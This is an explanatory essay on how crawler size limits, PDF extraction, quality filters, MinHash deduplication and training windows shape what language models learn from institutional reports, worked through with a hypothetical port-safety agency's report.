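# How mirrored, truncated and re-uploaded documents distort what language models learn about institutions

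## How a policy report becomes training text

A language model is a program that predicts text. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, it learns from an enormous body of writing, most of it from the web. This stage supplies most of what the model can later state about a government, an agency or a company without looking anything up. Few institutions send their reports to developers. The text is instead collected by a crawler, a program that visits web addresses and stores what it finds there. A crawler may collect forty copies of one institution's report, only a fragment or a translation of another's, and nothing of a third's. How much does this unevenness affect the model's answers?

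### An invented report and its copies

A hypothetical port safety agency publishes a 200-page, 8 MB PDF. The main finding in its summary is that new inspection rules cut crane accidents by 40 per cent. An annex near the end explains that this figure covers only the ports that already kept full accident records, about a third of the total.

The agency is the issuer, the institution that wrote or formally published the document. Besides the agency's own file, there are other traces of the report on the web. A reader has posted the first hundred pages, which include the summary but not the annex, on a document-sharing site. That file is both a re-upload (a copy that someone other than the issuer posted) and a truncated copy (one with part of the document cut off). A consultation draft that is still online gives the figure as 25 per cent. It is a different version, a text that differs in substance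 from another issue of the same document, as a revision or a superseded policy does. A foreign shipping portal carries a machine translation, made by software with no human translator. Thirty news items repeat the summary sentence nearly word for word, and none mentions the annex. They are separate documents that share a sentence with the report, not copies of it. Nobody has yet made a mirror, a complete copy of the document or of the whole site at another address.

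### What outsiders can see of the process

Only a few developers show how they turn collected documents into training text. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 models and model groups against 24 disclosure items about pretraining. The median entry met six. Entries whose developers had released only the finished model met at most ten, while those whose developers had also released data and code met at least 14. Even in this more open group, only three entries adequately broke down their text by subject area.

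European law has not changed this much so far. Developers who sell in the EU must publish a summary of their training data, and according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, large firms filling in the template should list the top 10 per cent of the domains they scraped. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group, reports in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no provider had named the websites it crawls. In its summary for the model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) gives the sources as "most forms of publicly available online data". For a newer model, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) adds that the company runs its own crawler and that its cleaning includes "deduplication and classification", but gives no further detail. An agency therefore cannot find out from these documents whether its site was included in the training data.

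The steps below come from the published methods of three projects. The Allen Institute for AI documented the data behind its Olmo 3 models, and Hugging Face documented FineWeb, a dataset of web pages, and FinePDFs, a dataset of PDFs. Laboratories that don't publish their methods may do any of this differently. The published counts describe web text or PDFs in general, so what happens to the port report is an inference from the projects' rules.

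### Crawling

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots that has run since 2007. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that one snapshot contains 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, an average of about 53 pages per host. If a ministry has tens of thousands of documents, any one snapshot contains only a sample of them.

The number of pages Common Crawl collects from a site depends heavily on links. In Julius and Nagel's *List of 1,000 websites* (2022), an exchange on Common Crawl's mailing list, the engineer Sebastian Nagel explains that the selection is partly random and partly based on how central a site is in the web's network of links, with higher-ranking sites allowed more pages. Common Crawl attributes the small number of pages retained from its own website in 2020 to the site's lower popularity at the time. The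 crawler also obeys robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner states what crawlers may fetch, and tries not to overload servers. Common Crawl warns that, as a result, page counts only partly match a domain's importance, and highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented. Mistakes also affect coverage. According to Common Crawl, a faulty exclusion list kept a number of two-part country domains, addresses of the "co.uk" type, out of certain crawls from September 2022 to October 2023.

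File format also matters. Nagel writes that the crawler clearly favours HTML, the format of ordinary web pages, and Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) puts PDFs at about 0.6 per cent of the crawl. The port agency's PDF is also cut off, because the crawler now keeps only about the first 5 megabytes of any file. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (Foppiano, 2026) shows that a PDF cut in this way usually yields no text. Unless a developer downloads the file again, the agency's own report can drop out at the first step. The thirty news items avoid both problems because they are small web pages.

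The crawl file stores each captured page in raw form, with its address and the details of the request. At this stage the text still has its provenance, the record of where it came from.

### Text extraction

Next, software extracts the readable text from the stored file. On a web page this means discarding menus, advertisements and code, though tools differ in what else they discard. C4, an older dataset used to train many models, kept only lines that end in a full stop or similar mark. Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, points out that such a rule deletes every heading, since headings do not end in full stops. Applied to a web edition of the port report, it would remove the line "Annex C: Limits of the accident data" and leave the sentences under it without a label. When Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) tried the rule for *The FineWeb Datasets*, it removed around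 30 per cent of all tokens (the units of text a model reads, usually words or parts of words).

PDFs are harder to extract text from because a PDF is a list of drawing instructions (this letter here, that line there), and the extractor has to infer the order of the text and the shape of the tables. Hugging Face found that tables frequently came out with misaligned columns or without their headers. Its clean-up also deleted lines that recur at the top or bottom of the pages, which removes headers, footers, watermarks and company names. This is a sensible way to remove clutter, but it would also reduce the port agency's name, printed at the top of all 200 pages, to a mention on the title page and wherever the prose uses it. For scanned documents, Hugging Face used a model that transcribes images of pages. On blank or purely graphic pages, the model sometimes produced a fluent paragraph that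 wasn't in the document. The team estimated that this affected roughly one page in a thousand and filtered for it.

### Filtering and deduplication

Most of what a crawler collects never reaches a model. For Olmo 3, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) began with 252.6 billion web documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots. They removed blocklisted sites, documents that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or internal repetition, spam, and anything not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents. The language filter removes the port report's machine translation into Portuguese, but it would keep a Portuguese report machine-translated into English.

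Olmo 3's PDFs came from a separate crawl that focused on academic sites, and the team filtered them under separate rules. It dropped any document that was more than 30 per cent tables or more than 20 per cent numbers, and deleted web addresses from the rest. Nobody has published how many government reports such rules would exclude, but reports full of accident statistics are at risk.

Developers also score documents for quality with a classifier, a small program trained on examples of good and bad text. Olmo 3's good examples were mostly instructions, chatbot conversations and plain-language answers to questions, none of which closely resemble a report in official prose. One of Hugging Face's scoring guides for PDFs gives "administrative documents" two points out of five, as coherent text that lacks educational value. Hugging Face used that score only to remove junk below one point, so the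 low mark did not exclude administrative documents from the main FinePDFs dataset, though a stricter cutoff would have.

Deduplication, the removal of repeated documents or passages, happens at about the same stage. It cut Olmo 3's web collection from 38.8 billion documents to 9.7 billion. Penedo and colleagues list mirrors and aggregators among the sources of the repetition. When software finds a cluster of matching documents, it keeps one, regardless of who wrote the text. FineWeb kept a random member of the cluster, and for near-identical web pages Olmo 3 kept the one with the latest crawl date. If somebody did mirror the port report, deduplication could keep the mirror and remove the agency's original.

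### Mixing

The developer then decides how much of each kind of text to use. Ettinger and colleagues sorted their web documents into 24 topics and, within each topic, 20 grades of quality. To set the proportions, they trained many very small models on different mixtures and compared the scores, which led them to raise the share of science and software. They also deliberately reintroduced repetition. In their example, the worst 40 per cent of a topic is removed and the best 5 per cent appears seven times. These choices for web text depend on topic and quality score, not on who issued the document.

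Most datasets store a document's web address in a column beside the text, but developers generally feed the model only the text column. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, observe that models therefore "process all content as equivalent samples", whereas a human reader would take the source into account. They and others have tried leaving the address in. *MAPLE* (2026), a study of news text, notes that an address can contain a country code, a regional domain and the identity of the outlet. But an address may not show who issued a document if the document is stored on a commercial file host. Such hosts, including Amazon's and Google's storage services, are among the biggest sources of English PDFs in Hugging Face's collection, although official sites such as the US government's govinfo also rank high.

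### Training

The remaining text is a very long stream of tokens. The model reads a stretch of it and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable after the same text. It repeats this across the whole stream, which for Olmo 3 was a mixture of nearly six trillion tokens.

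The stretches have a fixed length. According to Freeburg, most pretraining still uses windows of 8,192 tokens. At 500 words a page, the port report would run to about 130,000 tokens, or 16 windows. The summary would fall in the first window and the annex in one of the last, so the model would never process the 40 per cent figure and its caveat together during this stage. Olmo 3 has a later, much shorter stage with windows of up to about 65,000 tokens, which is still only half the report. The model may still learn the caveat, particularly if the annex restates the figure. A news item fits in a single window, and it gives the figure and the agency's name without the caveat.

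### Memory, belief and the argument

Memorising this text is easy to confuse with believing it. A model has memorised a passage of its training data if it can reproduce the passage word for word, for example by completing the agency's summary sentence when given the first half. It believes the answer it gives consistently when people ask the question in different ways. A model that completes the sentence correctly but answers 25 per cent when a user asks how much safer the cranes became has memorised the finding without believing it.

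The word describes only behaviour. Whether anything inside a model resembles a person's conviction is disputed, but the argument here does not depend on the answer. An agency worried about what the public hears from a model has reason to care about the model's answers, which anyone can check by asking it questions.

The argument about institutions has four premises.

1. What the web holds of a report depends on copying, file size and language more than on authority, which is a source's standing to settle a particular question. The port agency has authority over what the port agency found, and a news site does not.
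2. Data cleaning does not undo this.
3. Models learn text they have seen more often better, and believe it more strongly.
4. Models do not weigh their sources well enough to correct for the imbalance.

Therefore a model's view of an institution partly reflects what other people happened to copy.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If cleaning reduced every report to a single complete copy from its issuer, the state of the web beforehand would hardly matter. If repetition had no effect on what a model learns, thirty news items would count for no more than one. If a model could identify the agency's own text and give it priority, it might be trained on all thirty and still give the caveat. If all four premises hold, the likely answer to a question about crane safety is 40 per cent, with no mention of the ports that the figure leaves out. The conclusion includes the word "partly" because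 an institution's own pages are also in the training text, and much of what others copy from them is accurate.

Very few experiments have tested any of this on policy reports. Most of the relevant evidence comes from other kinds of text, such as news, encyclopedia articles and invented biographies, so applying it to institutions is an inference.

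## What counts as a copy, and which copies deduplication removes

The second premise, that data cleaning does not undo the unevenness of the web, depends largely on deduplication. Deduplication software compares wording, which is an imperfect guide to whether two files are the same document. At common settings, it would merge the port agency's draft with its final report, and it would usually keep a copy containing only the first half of the report as a separate document.

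### Kinds of sameness

Two files are byte-identical if they agree in every bit. Anyone who downloads the port agency's PDF and puts it on another server unchanged makes a byte-identical copy. Software finds such copies by computing a hash of each file, a short fingerprint derived from the whole content, and looking for repeated hashes.

Different files can also contain identical text. If an archivist opens the PDF and saves it again, the program may write a new date into the file, which changes its fingerprint. Software can still match the two files by extracting the text and hashing that.

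Exact matching misses a copy if even one character differs, and small differences are common. *Institutional Books* (2026), an account of cleaning up scanned library books, notes that two scans of the same page usually produce slightly different text. Khan, Underwood and colleagues (2024) add in *LSHBloom* that journals edit preprints before publishing them and that different extraction programs read the same PDF differently. These differences produce near-duplicates, which share most but not all of their wording.

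Versions differ in substance, but a revised policy may change one number or every chapter, so two versions may or may not be near-duplicates. A translation or a journalist's summary can also have the same content as the original in different words. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a plain-language account of how the company built the dataset of that name, explains that its matching compares only characters and words. Software that compares meaning exists, but according to Khan and colleagues it needs far more computing power because it runs a language model on the text.

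### How software measures similarity

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard similarity of two sets, A and B. It is the number of elements they share divided by the number that occur in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For text, the elements are short runs of words. FineWeb uses overlapping runs of five. The port agency's sentence "new inspection rules cut crane accidents by 40 per cent" has ten words and therefore six runs, from "new inspection rules cut crane" to "accidents by 40 per cent". Suppose the draft has the same sentence with 25 in place of 40. Three of the six runs contain the number, so the sentences share only the other three. Together they have nine different runs, so their similarity is three ninths, or one third.

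Developers can't compute this for every pair of documents, because a billion documents form about 500 quadrillion pairs. Instead they use MinHash, a method from 1997 that reduces each document to a short list of numbers. A hash function gives each five-word run a number that looks random but is always the same for that run. The software applies the function to every run in a document and keeps only the smallest number.

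This works because every run that occurs in either of two documents is equally likely to have the smallest number. The documents keep the same number exactly when the run with the smallest number occurs in both. The chance of that is the number of shared runs divided by the number of runs that occur in either document, which is the Jaccard similarity.

A single agreement could be luck, so FineWeb repeats the procedure with 112 hash functions. It splits the 112 results into 14 buckets of 8 and matches two documents if all eight numbers agree in at least one bucket. Penedo and colleagues derive the chance of a match for two documents with similarity s:

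1. All eight numbers in a given bucket agree with probability s⁸.
2. That bucket therefore fails to match with probability 1 − s⁸.
3. All 14 buckets fail with probability (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.
4. At least one bucket matches with probability 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

The buckets also make the search fast, since the software only has to look up which documents have the same eight numbers in the same place. But they blur the similarity threshold. FineWeb's threshold is 0.75, but its method matches 56 per cent of pairs with a similarity of 0.7 and misses 8 per cent at 0.8. RefinedWeb, an earlier dataset, used 450 buckets of 20, which gives a sharper cutoff but requires 9,000 hashes per document. Penedo and colleagues decided that the extra precision was not worth the extra computation.

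### The port report at these settings

Ettinger and colleagues applied FineWeb's settings to the PDFs for Olmo 3, so those settings are realistic ones to test on the port report. At 500 words a page, the report has about 100,000 words and, if few phrases recur, about as many distinct five-word runs. A copy that breaks off early contains only runs that are also in the full report, so its similarity to the report is the share of the report's text that it contains.

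| Text compared with the final report | Similarity | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 pages | 0.5 | 5% |
| First 150 pages | 0.75 | 77% |
| First 180 pages | 0.9 | over 99.9% |
| Scan with one word in 20 misread | 0.6 | 21% |
| Scan with one word in 50 misread | 0.82 | 96% |
| Draft with the main figure different in ten places | 0.999 | over 99.9% |
| News item that quotes the summary sentence | under 0.001 | almost 0 |

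Deduplication would keep the reader's hundred-page re-upload 19 times out of 20, and the training data would then contain the summary twice and the annex once. It would usually keep a poor scan of the complete report as well. Each misread word changes the five five-word runs that contain it, so errors in 5 per cent of the words reduce the similarity to 0.6.

By contrast, the software would almost certainly match the draft with the published version and delete one of them, even though their figures differ. Changing 40 to 25 in ten places affects at most 50 runs of words out of 100,000, and Jaccard similarity gives every run equal weight, whether it comes from the main finding or the list of abbreviations. If the agency had rewritten much of the draft before publication, the software would keep both texts.

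Deduplication would also keep all thirty news items, unless some were copies of one agency story. A single shared sentence is far too little to make two whole documents match.

FineWeb then joins matching pairs into clusters, which can change the outcome for a fragment. If A and B each match C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and B do not match each other. Suppose the web also held copies of the port report with 130 and 165 pages. Each copy would be more than 75 per cent similar to the next longer one, so the 100-page fragment, the two longer copies and the full report would probably form one cluster. FineWeb would keep one of the four at random, with a three in four chance of keeping a truncated copy.

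Some developers check the matches before deleting anything. Ettinger and colleagues computed the actual similarity of the documents within each cluster for web pages, but not for PDFs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents an open-weight model from the company Reflection, describes a check based on edit distance, the number of words or word parts that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. Reflection skipped this check in some cases to save computing on very long documents and highly repetitive clusters. Such checks can distinguish a fragment from a full report, but not the port agency's draft from its final report, because those two are almost identical in wording.

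### Which copy survives

The common tools do not give priority to the issuer's copy. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a project that used Hugging Face's Datatrove software to collect European Portuguese web text, points out that the software chooses at random within each cluster by default, as FineWeb did. *RedPajama* (2024), another open dataset, processed the Common Crawl snapshots from newest to oldest and so kept the latest capture, much as Olmo 3 did for its web pages. Khan and colleagues' software, designed for documents that arrive in a stream, compares each new document with those it has already processed and keeps the first to arrive.

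Reflection's method could most easily accommodate a rule based on who issued a document. When two documents match, its software ranks them by "configured source priorities", document quality and fixed tie-breaking rules, then removes the lower-ranked one. A developer could use these priorities to rank government sites above re-uploads. When identical code files appear in several repositories, Reflection ranks them by the repository's popularity, measured by its stars (user bookmarks) and forks (user copies).

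Software would have to identify issuers before it could favour them. Khan and colleagues observe that information about a document's origin is often missing or unreliable in the collections they work with, for instance because two archives describe the same paper differently.

When the texts are identical, the choice of which copy to keep affects only the stored address. This could still matter if the developer later removes certain sites or includes the address in the training text. With near-duplicates, the choice also affects the text the model is trained on. If the port agency's draft and final report form a cluster of two, FineWeb's rule is equally likely to keep either. A rule that keeps the copy with the latest crawl date could easily keep the draft, because crawl dates are unrelated to publication dates.

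### Copies of institutional PDFs

Most published counts of duplicates describe the web in general, but *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) reports them for 26 crawls of German universities and other institutions that award doctorates, made between October 2012 and June 2025. The crawler captured PDFs 84.9 million times. Comparing hashes reduced these captures to 15.0 million distinct files. The team extracted usable text from 13.0 million of the files, and hashing those texts reduced the number to 10.6 million.

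On average, the crawler captured each distinct file between five and six times. Most of this repetition may not involve copying, because a crawler that returns every six months collects unchanged files again, and 58 per cent of the unique PDF texts appear in more than one crawl. The second reduction is a better guide to copying, because it removed the 18 per cent of extracted texts that repeated the text of a different file. The team used only exact matching, so near-duplicates and most versions are still among the 10.6 million.

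Idahl and colleagues also recorded every address and capture date for each text, and linked different texts that had appeared at the same address at different times. A developer can therefore delete duplicate text and still keep the list of places where it appeared.

Deduplication removed only 2.3 per cent of Olmo 3's PDFs, but we can infer little from that about how often people copy reports. Ettinger and colleagues began with 238 million unique PDFs, so the repeated captures were already gone. The 2.3 per cent are the near-duplicates that MinHash found among the 160 million left after language filtering and text extraction. For the web pages, where they report both steps, exact matching removed 67 per cent of the documents and near-duplicate matching removed 23 per cent of the rest.

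For many institutional PDFs, absence from the general datasets may be a bigger problem than repetition. Idahl and colleagues searched three large German text collections, two of them built from Common Crawl, for near-duplicates of their own documents, and found a likely match for only 18 per cent of their German PDFs. The search can miss matches and returns some false ones, and much of the material is academic papers. Still, the result suggests that most PDFs on these institutions' own sites never reached the collections that many developers use.

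### Document-sharing sites

The best-known count of document-sharing sites comes from "Inside the secret list of websites that make AI like ChatGPT sound smart", which The Washington Post published in April 2023. The newspaper worked with researchers at the Allen Institute for AI to analyze C4, which contains text from 15 million websites in a single 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. Scribd, where people upload documents for subscribers to read, ranked third behind Google Patents and Wikipedia, The Post Millennial reported. A site for pirated e-books also ranked high.

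A site could rank high in C4 while supplying only a small share of its text. *Website Rank in Common Crawl's C4 AI Dataset* (Tietze, 2023) puts washingtonpost.com in eleventh place with 55 million tokens, or 0.04 per cent of the total. Scribd must have supplied more than that, but the ranking doesn't show how much of its text came from institutions' reports or whether those reports were complete. C4 also leaves out PDFs, because it consists of web pages. Hugging Face's newer list of the main sources of English PDFs is closer to the case of the port report, and commercial storage services rank high on it. Both counts show that training data normally includes text from hosts other than the issuer.

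### Passages repeated across documents

Removing duplicate documents leaves many duplicate passages. In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues at Tencent removed near-duplicate documents from a web collection, split the remaining text into lines and counted how often each line occurred. Only 54 per cent of the text was in lines that occurred once. Another 22 per cent was in lines that occurred two to four times, and 11 per cent was in lines that occurred more than twenty times. The most frequent passages were mainly menus, copyright notices and advertisements, while the less frequent ones included quotations, reposted paragraphs and text shared by different versions.

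Several developers delete repeated passages as well as repeated documents, but often only when the passages are long. Ettinger and colleagues removed repeated strings of 500 bytes or more, and *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a minimum of 50 tokens. The port agency's summary sentence is shorter than either limit, so thirty news items could repeat it and neither rule would remove it.

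Wang and colleagues wanted to reach shorter passages without deleting every ordinary repetition. Their method counts how often a passage occurs and how long it is, then sets the number of copies to keep. For a passage with C copies and a length of L characters, up to 512, their settings give

copies kept = 1 + (C × 0.97^(C−1) − 1) × (1 − L/512)

rounded up to a whole number, with a minimum of one. Suppose the port agency's sentence runs to 120 characters and occurs in 33 places: the report, the re-upload, all thirty news items and, with 25 in place of 40, the draft. The draft's sentence counts as the same passage because the method replaces numbers with a placeholder when it compares passages, so that a template with a new date or price still matches. If the developer uses this method alone, without removing duplicate documents first, it keeps ten copies. That is much less repetition than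 before, although the sentence still occurs ten times and the caveat in the annex perhaps twice.

The method orders documents by identification number and keeps the copy that comes first, so the issuer's copy has no priority here either. If the draft comes before the final report, the method could delete the final figure from the agency's own summary and leave the superseded figure in the draft.

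In the team's tests, cleaning at this finer level improved the models slightly. A model trained on the original collection averaged 51.9 on eight benchmarks, most of them tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The average was 51.5 when only duplicate documents were removed, and 52.9 when the new method was applied as well. Keeping only one copy of every repeated passage gave 52.1, which supports the team's view that some repetition is worth keeping. But each model was trained on about 295 billion tokens, less than 5 per cent of the original collection, so its training data would have contained far fewer repeats than the whole collection.

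### How much repetition to remove

Penedo and colleagues ran MinHash across all 96 Common Crawl snapshots together, from newest to oldest, because they initially assumed that more deduplication is always better. This reduced 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion, but a model trained on a sample of the result scored little better than one trained on text with its duplicates left in.

To find out why, the team examined a snapshot from late 2013. Deduplication had removed about 90 per cent of it because it matched text in later snapshots. They trained one model on the remaining 10 per cent and another on the removed text, which they first deduplicated on its own. The model trained on the removed text was better. The remaining text contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages. A likely reason is that useful pages tend to stay online and appear again in later snapshots, so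 deduplication removes the older captures and leaves mostly text that soon disappeared from the web.

The team then deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and gave clearly better scores. Further cleaning across snapshots, such as keeping one page per address or one occurrence of each line, made the scores worse again. FineWeb can therefore include a page once for every snapshot that captured it, up to 96 times. If the port agency had published its report as a web page and kept it online for ten years, the report could have far more weight than a news item that disappeared after a month.

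Penedo and colleagues point out a weakness in their own tests. Their models read 350 billion tokens, less than 2 per cent of the 20 trillion, and a sample that small contains few of the repeats. In a simulation with 100 identical snapshots, many documents appeared up to eight times in a sample of that size, although each appeared 100 times in the full data. The tests therefore don't show that the repetition would be harmless to a model trained on all the data.

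In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) examined separately whether much-copied documents are better and whether a model benefits from reading all the copies, two questions that the FineWeb tests combine. They cut a filtered web dataset from 3.8 trillion tokens to 138 billion in four ways, trained a model on each sample and averaged each model's scores on 22 tasks.

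| How the sample was chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| Whole groups of duplicates, with all their copies | 34.1 |
| One copy of each document, then a random sample | 41.7 |
| Random sample with no prior deduplication | 44.4 |
| One copy each of documents with seven or more duplicates | 45.8 |

Keeping the copies did the most harm, but choosing documents because they had many copies and then keeping one of each gave the best result of the four. A much-copied document is also more likely to appear in the plain random sample, since each copy is another chance of selection, but it rarely appears there twice. These results are the evidence for the view that repetition signals importance. They support using the number of copies to choose documents, and they count against training on the copies themselves.

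The number of copies is not a reliable sign of quality for the most copied text. *Zyda-2* (2024), which describes another open dataset, reports that the largest clusters of duplicates consist mostly of repeated advertisements and licence templates, with close to a million documents in one of them. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a version of FineWeb for other languages, reports that in most of the languages it checked, quality filters rejected an unusually large share of documents that occurred only once and of those that occurred most often. The filters rejected the smallest share of documents in between.

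FineWeb2 turned this pattern into a procedure called rehydration. It removes duplicates across all snapshots, records how many copies each document had, and then repeats documents up to ten times. It gives the most repeats to documents from the cluster sizes that the filters rejected least. Rehydration generally improved the models. In French, a page that the crawler found only once appears once in the training data, while a page with a moderate number of copies may appear ten times. Repeated captures of the same address also count as copies, so a page can be repeated more just because it stayed online.

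The developers judged all these choices by general benchmarks, none of which tested whether a model reports an agency's findings correctly. An average over the whole web can be wrong for official documents. A technical report that exists on only one government server and was captured once belongs to a group that is poor on average because it is full of spam and broken pages. Rehydration therefore gives the report the lowest weight, however good it is. Some cleaning deliberately preserves the web's unevenness in this way, because for most text the unevenness carries useful information.

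### Versions

When versions of a document are similar enough to exceed the deduplication threshold, only one is kept, and the rule for choosing it may have nothing to do with which is current. Otherwise, all of them stay in the data, and the model trains on superseded statements together with current ones.

*Institutional Books 1.0* (2025), which describes a dataset of books from Harvard's library, counted successive editions of a book as duplicates if their text was nearly identical. It looked for a method that would not group editions with clear additions. The team marked the duplicates but kept them, because different users might need different editions. Few web datasets have anything as reliable as a library catalogue to help with such decisions.

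In *Dated Data*, Cheng and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when old versions survive. Developers usually announce a cutoff date, when they stopped collecting training text. The team estimated an "effective cutoff" for individual sources by testing which dated versions of a text a model predicted best. For Wikipedia, they compared versions of the same articles from different months. If a model predicts the 2019 wording better than the 2022 wording, its knowledge of those articles is effectively from 2019, regardless of the announced cutoff.

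Effective cutoffs often differed greatly from the announced ones, for two reasons found in open training datasets. New Common Crawl snapshots contain much old text, and deduplication misses many near-duplicate copies of older articles. Together, the old versions outweigh the current one and pull the effective date back. Wikipedia articles change often and many sites copy them, so the effect may be smaller for a policy that an institution revises once a year. But the mechanism would be the same, because deduplication matches a superseded policy to its successor only if the wording is close enough.

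Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards that the company requires as its models become more capable. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023, replaced it in October 2024 and issued another revision in February 2026. A crawl may collect all of these, along with copies and commentary on other sites. If Anthropic rewrote whole sections between versions, both texts would probably survive deduplication, and a model could learn commitments that the company has since changed. If it altered only a few clauses, deduplication would probably merge the two texts and keep one at random or by crawl date, regardless of which version is in force.

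## Truncated and partial copies

A long report can be cut short or split up at three points before a model trains on it. The crawler stops downloading a file at a size limit. Extraction and filtering software then drops pages, tables and notes from files that downloaded completely. Finally, the training software splits the remaining text into pieces of fixed length, which deletes nothing but can put a finding and its caveat in different pieces.

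### The crawler's size limit

Crawlers need a limit on file size because some addresses never stop sending data. Common Crawl's *Content is truncated* gives radio streams as an example. The limit also stops single sites from filling the archive. In Allison's *Archiving enriched common crawl data?* (2022), an exchange on Common Crawl's mailing list, Sebastian Nagel gives the example of a domain allowed 2,000 captures. With a limit of 1 MiB per file (about a million bytes), the domain can add at most 2 GiB. With a limit of 1 GiB, it could add 2 TiB, when an entire monthly crawl took up less than 100 TiB.

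Common Crawl truncated files at 1 MiB until March 2025, when it raised the limit to 5 MiB. Ordinary web pages rarely reach either size, but PDFs often do. Nagel and Vaughan (2025), in *March 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*, report that the change reduced the share of truncated PDFs from 25.7 to 6.8 per cent and the share of truncated HTML pages from 2.2 to 0.04 per cent.

These are shares of documents, and the documents above the limit hold far more text than the rest. Foppiano, who works at Common Crawl, measured the difference in 7.9 million PDFs from the crawl of July and August 2021. A team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had downloaded that crawl's oversized files again in full (Wyatt, 2023, *New large-scale PDF corpus now publicly available*), so Foppiano could compare what the crawler kept with what it cut off.

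| PDFs in the 2021 collection | Share of documents | Share of text |
|---|---|---|
| Over 50 pages | 5.00% | 53.53% |
| Three pages or fewer (portrait format) | 46.2% | 6.46% |
| Truncated at 1 MiB | 23.06% | 63.08% |
| Would still be truncated at 5 MiB | 5.94% | 30.19% |

To find out how much text survives in the fragments, Foppiano cut the large files at 1 MiB again and ran two widely used extraction programs on both the fragments and the whole files. On the 1.2 million documents that both programs could process, PyMuPDF recovered 11.4 per cent of the text and PDFium recovered 1.4 per cent. The loss for the whole collection is the share of text in truncated files, E, multiplied by the share that the program fails to recover, 1 − r:

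- PyMuPDF: 63.08% × (1 − 0.114) ≈ 56%
- PDFium: 63.08% × (1 − 0.014) ≈ 62%

Weighting the documents differently lowers the first figure to 55 per cent, so Foppiano gives the loss as 55 to 62 per cent of all the text in the collection.

The recovery rates cover only two-thirds of the truncated files, mainly because technical errors stopped one program from processing many of the others. The 30.19 per cent figure for the 5 MiB limit is hypothetical because it applies the new limit to file sizes from 2021, and nobody has yet measured the lost text in a current crawl. The corresponding share of documents, 5.94 per cent, is at least close to the 6.8 per cent that Common Crawl found in 2025.

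Foppiano's collection contains PDFs of every kind, from menus to theses. *GovScape* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) provides a rougher comparison for official documents. It describes a search system for US government PDFs that a web archive collected in 2020. Of 10.5 million different files, 4.9 per cent had more than 50 pages, almost the same share as in Foppiano's collection. The team left out those 516,528 files to reduce computation. The remaining files average seven pages, so even if every excluded file had only 51 pages, the exclusion would have removed 27 per cent of all the pages.

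### Why a truncated PDF usually yields no text

Software often cannot read any of a truncated PDF, even the pages that were saved. A PDF stores its pages as many separate objects, and a table, normally at the end of the file, records where each object is. A program reads this table first, but the table is lost when the crawler cuts off the end of the file.

PDFium failed to open 96.7 per cent of the truncated files. PyMuPDF, which can rebuild a missing cross-reference table, opened 98.9 per cent of them. But the instructions for drawing the text were often cut off too, and 72.4 per cent of the files produced no text. A developer who counts only how many files open would record these as successes. Transcribing images of the pages doesn't help, because software can't draw a page without its data.

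About 41 per cent of the truncated PDFs use "Fast Web View", a layout that puts the first page and a table at the front of the file so that a browser can show the beginning while the rest downloads. PyMuPDF recovered 1.1 per cent of the text in these files, compared with 18.5 per cent in the others, even though the layout should have prevented such losses.

People who worked with the archive had known about the problem for years. Thompson (2019), in *1 MB limit question/observation*, reported that 28 of 131 PDFs in a small sample were truncated and "more-or-less unreadable". The size limit therefore usually removes a long report entirely instead of leaving a partial copy that a reader might notice.

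### What the archive would hold of the port report

The port agency's 8 MB file is about 7.6 MiB, so the crawler would keep roughly the first two-thirds of it under the 5 MiB limit. With that limit, PyMuPDF recovered 22 per cent of the text in files between 5 and 10 MiB, mostly from a minority of them. Of all the files above the limit, PyMuPDF extracted no text from 78 per cent and PDFium extracted none from 97 per cent. The agency's report would therefore most likely yield no text.

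If the pages are of similar size, the reader's re-upload of the first hundred takes up about 4 MB, which is under the limit, so the crawler would keep it whole. The crawler would also keep all thirty news items, and the consultation draft if it has fewer pictures. The archive would then contain the summary, the superseded figure and the press coverage, but not the annex.

A complete re-upload could also survive truncation if the person who posted it had compressed the images. Foppiano points out that images and embedded fonts make up most of the bytes in PDFs. An agency that fills its report with photographs may leave less text in the archive than one that publishes plain pages.

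This is good evidence for the first premise's claim about file size, at least for developers who take PDFs directly from Common Crawl. Many developers have not used PDFs at all. Hugging Face notes that developers have traditionally built their training datasets almost entirely from HTML. The size of the agency's file makes no difference to these datasets, because they can include only web pages about the report and not the PDF itself.

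### Downloading the files again

The obvious remedy is to download the file again from its original address. *CCpdf* (Turski, Stanisławek and colleagues, 2023) used the archive only as a list of addresses and downloaded every PDF from its own site. With addresses from the May 2022 crawl, 91 per cent of the downloads succeeded. For the 2021 collection, Digital Corpora's *CC-MAIN-2021-31-PDF-UNTRUNCATED Metadata* lists 2.02 million addresses with files over the limit, of which 1.92 million, or about 95 per cent, were successfully downloaded again.

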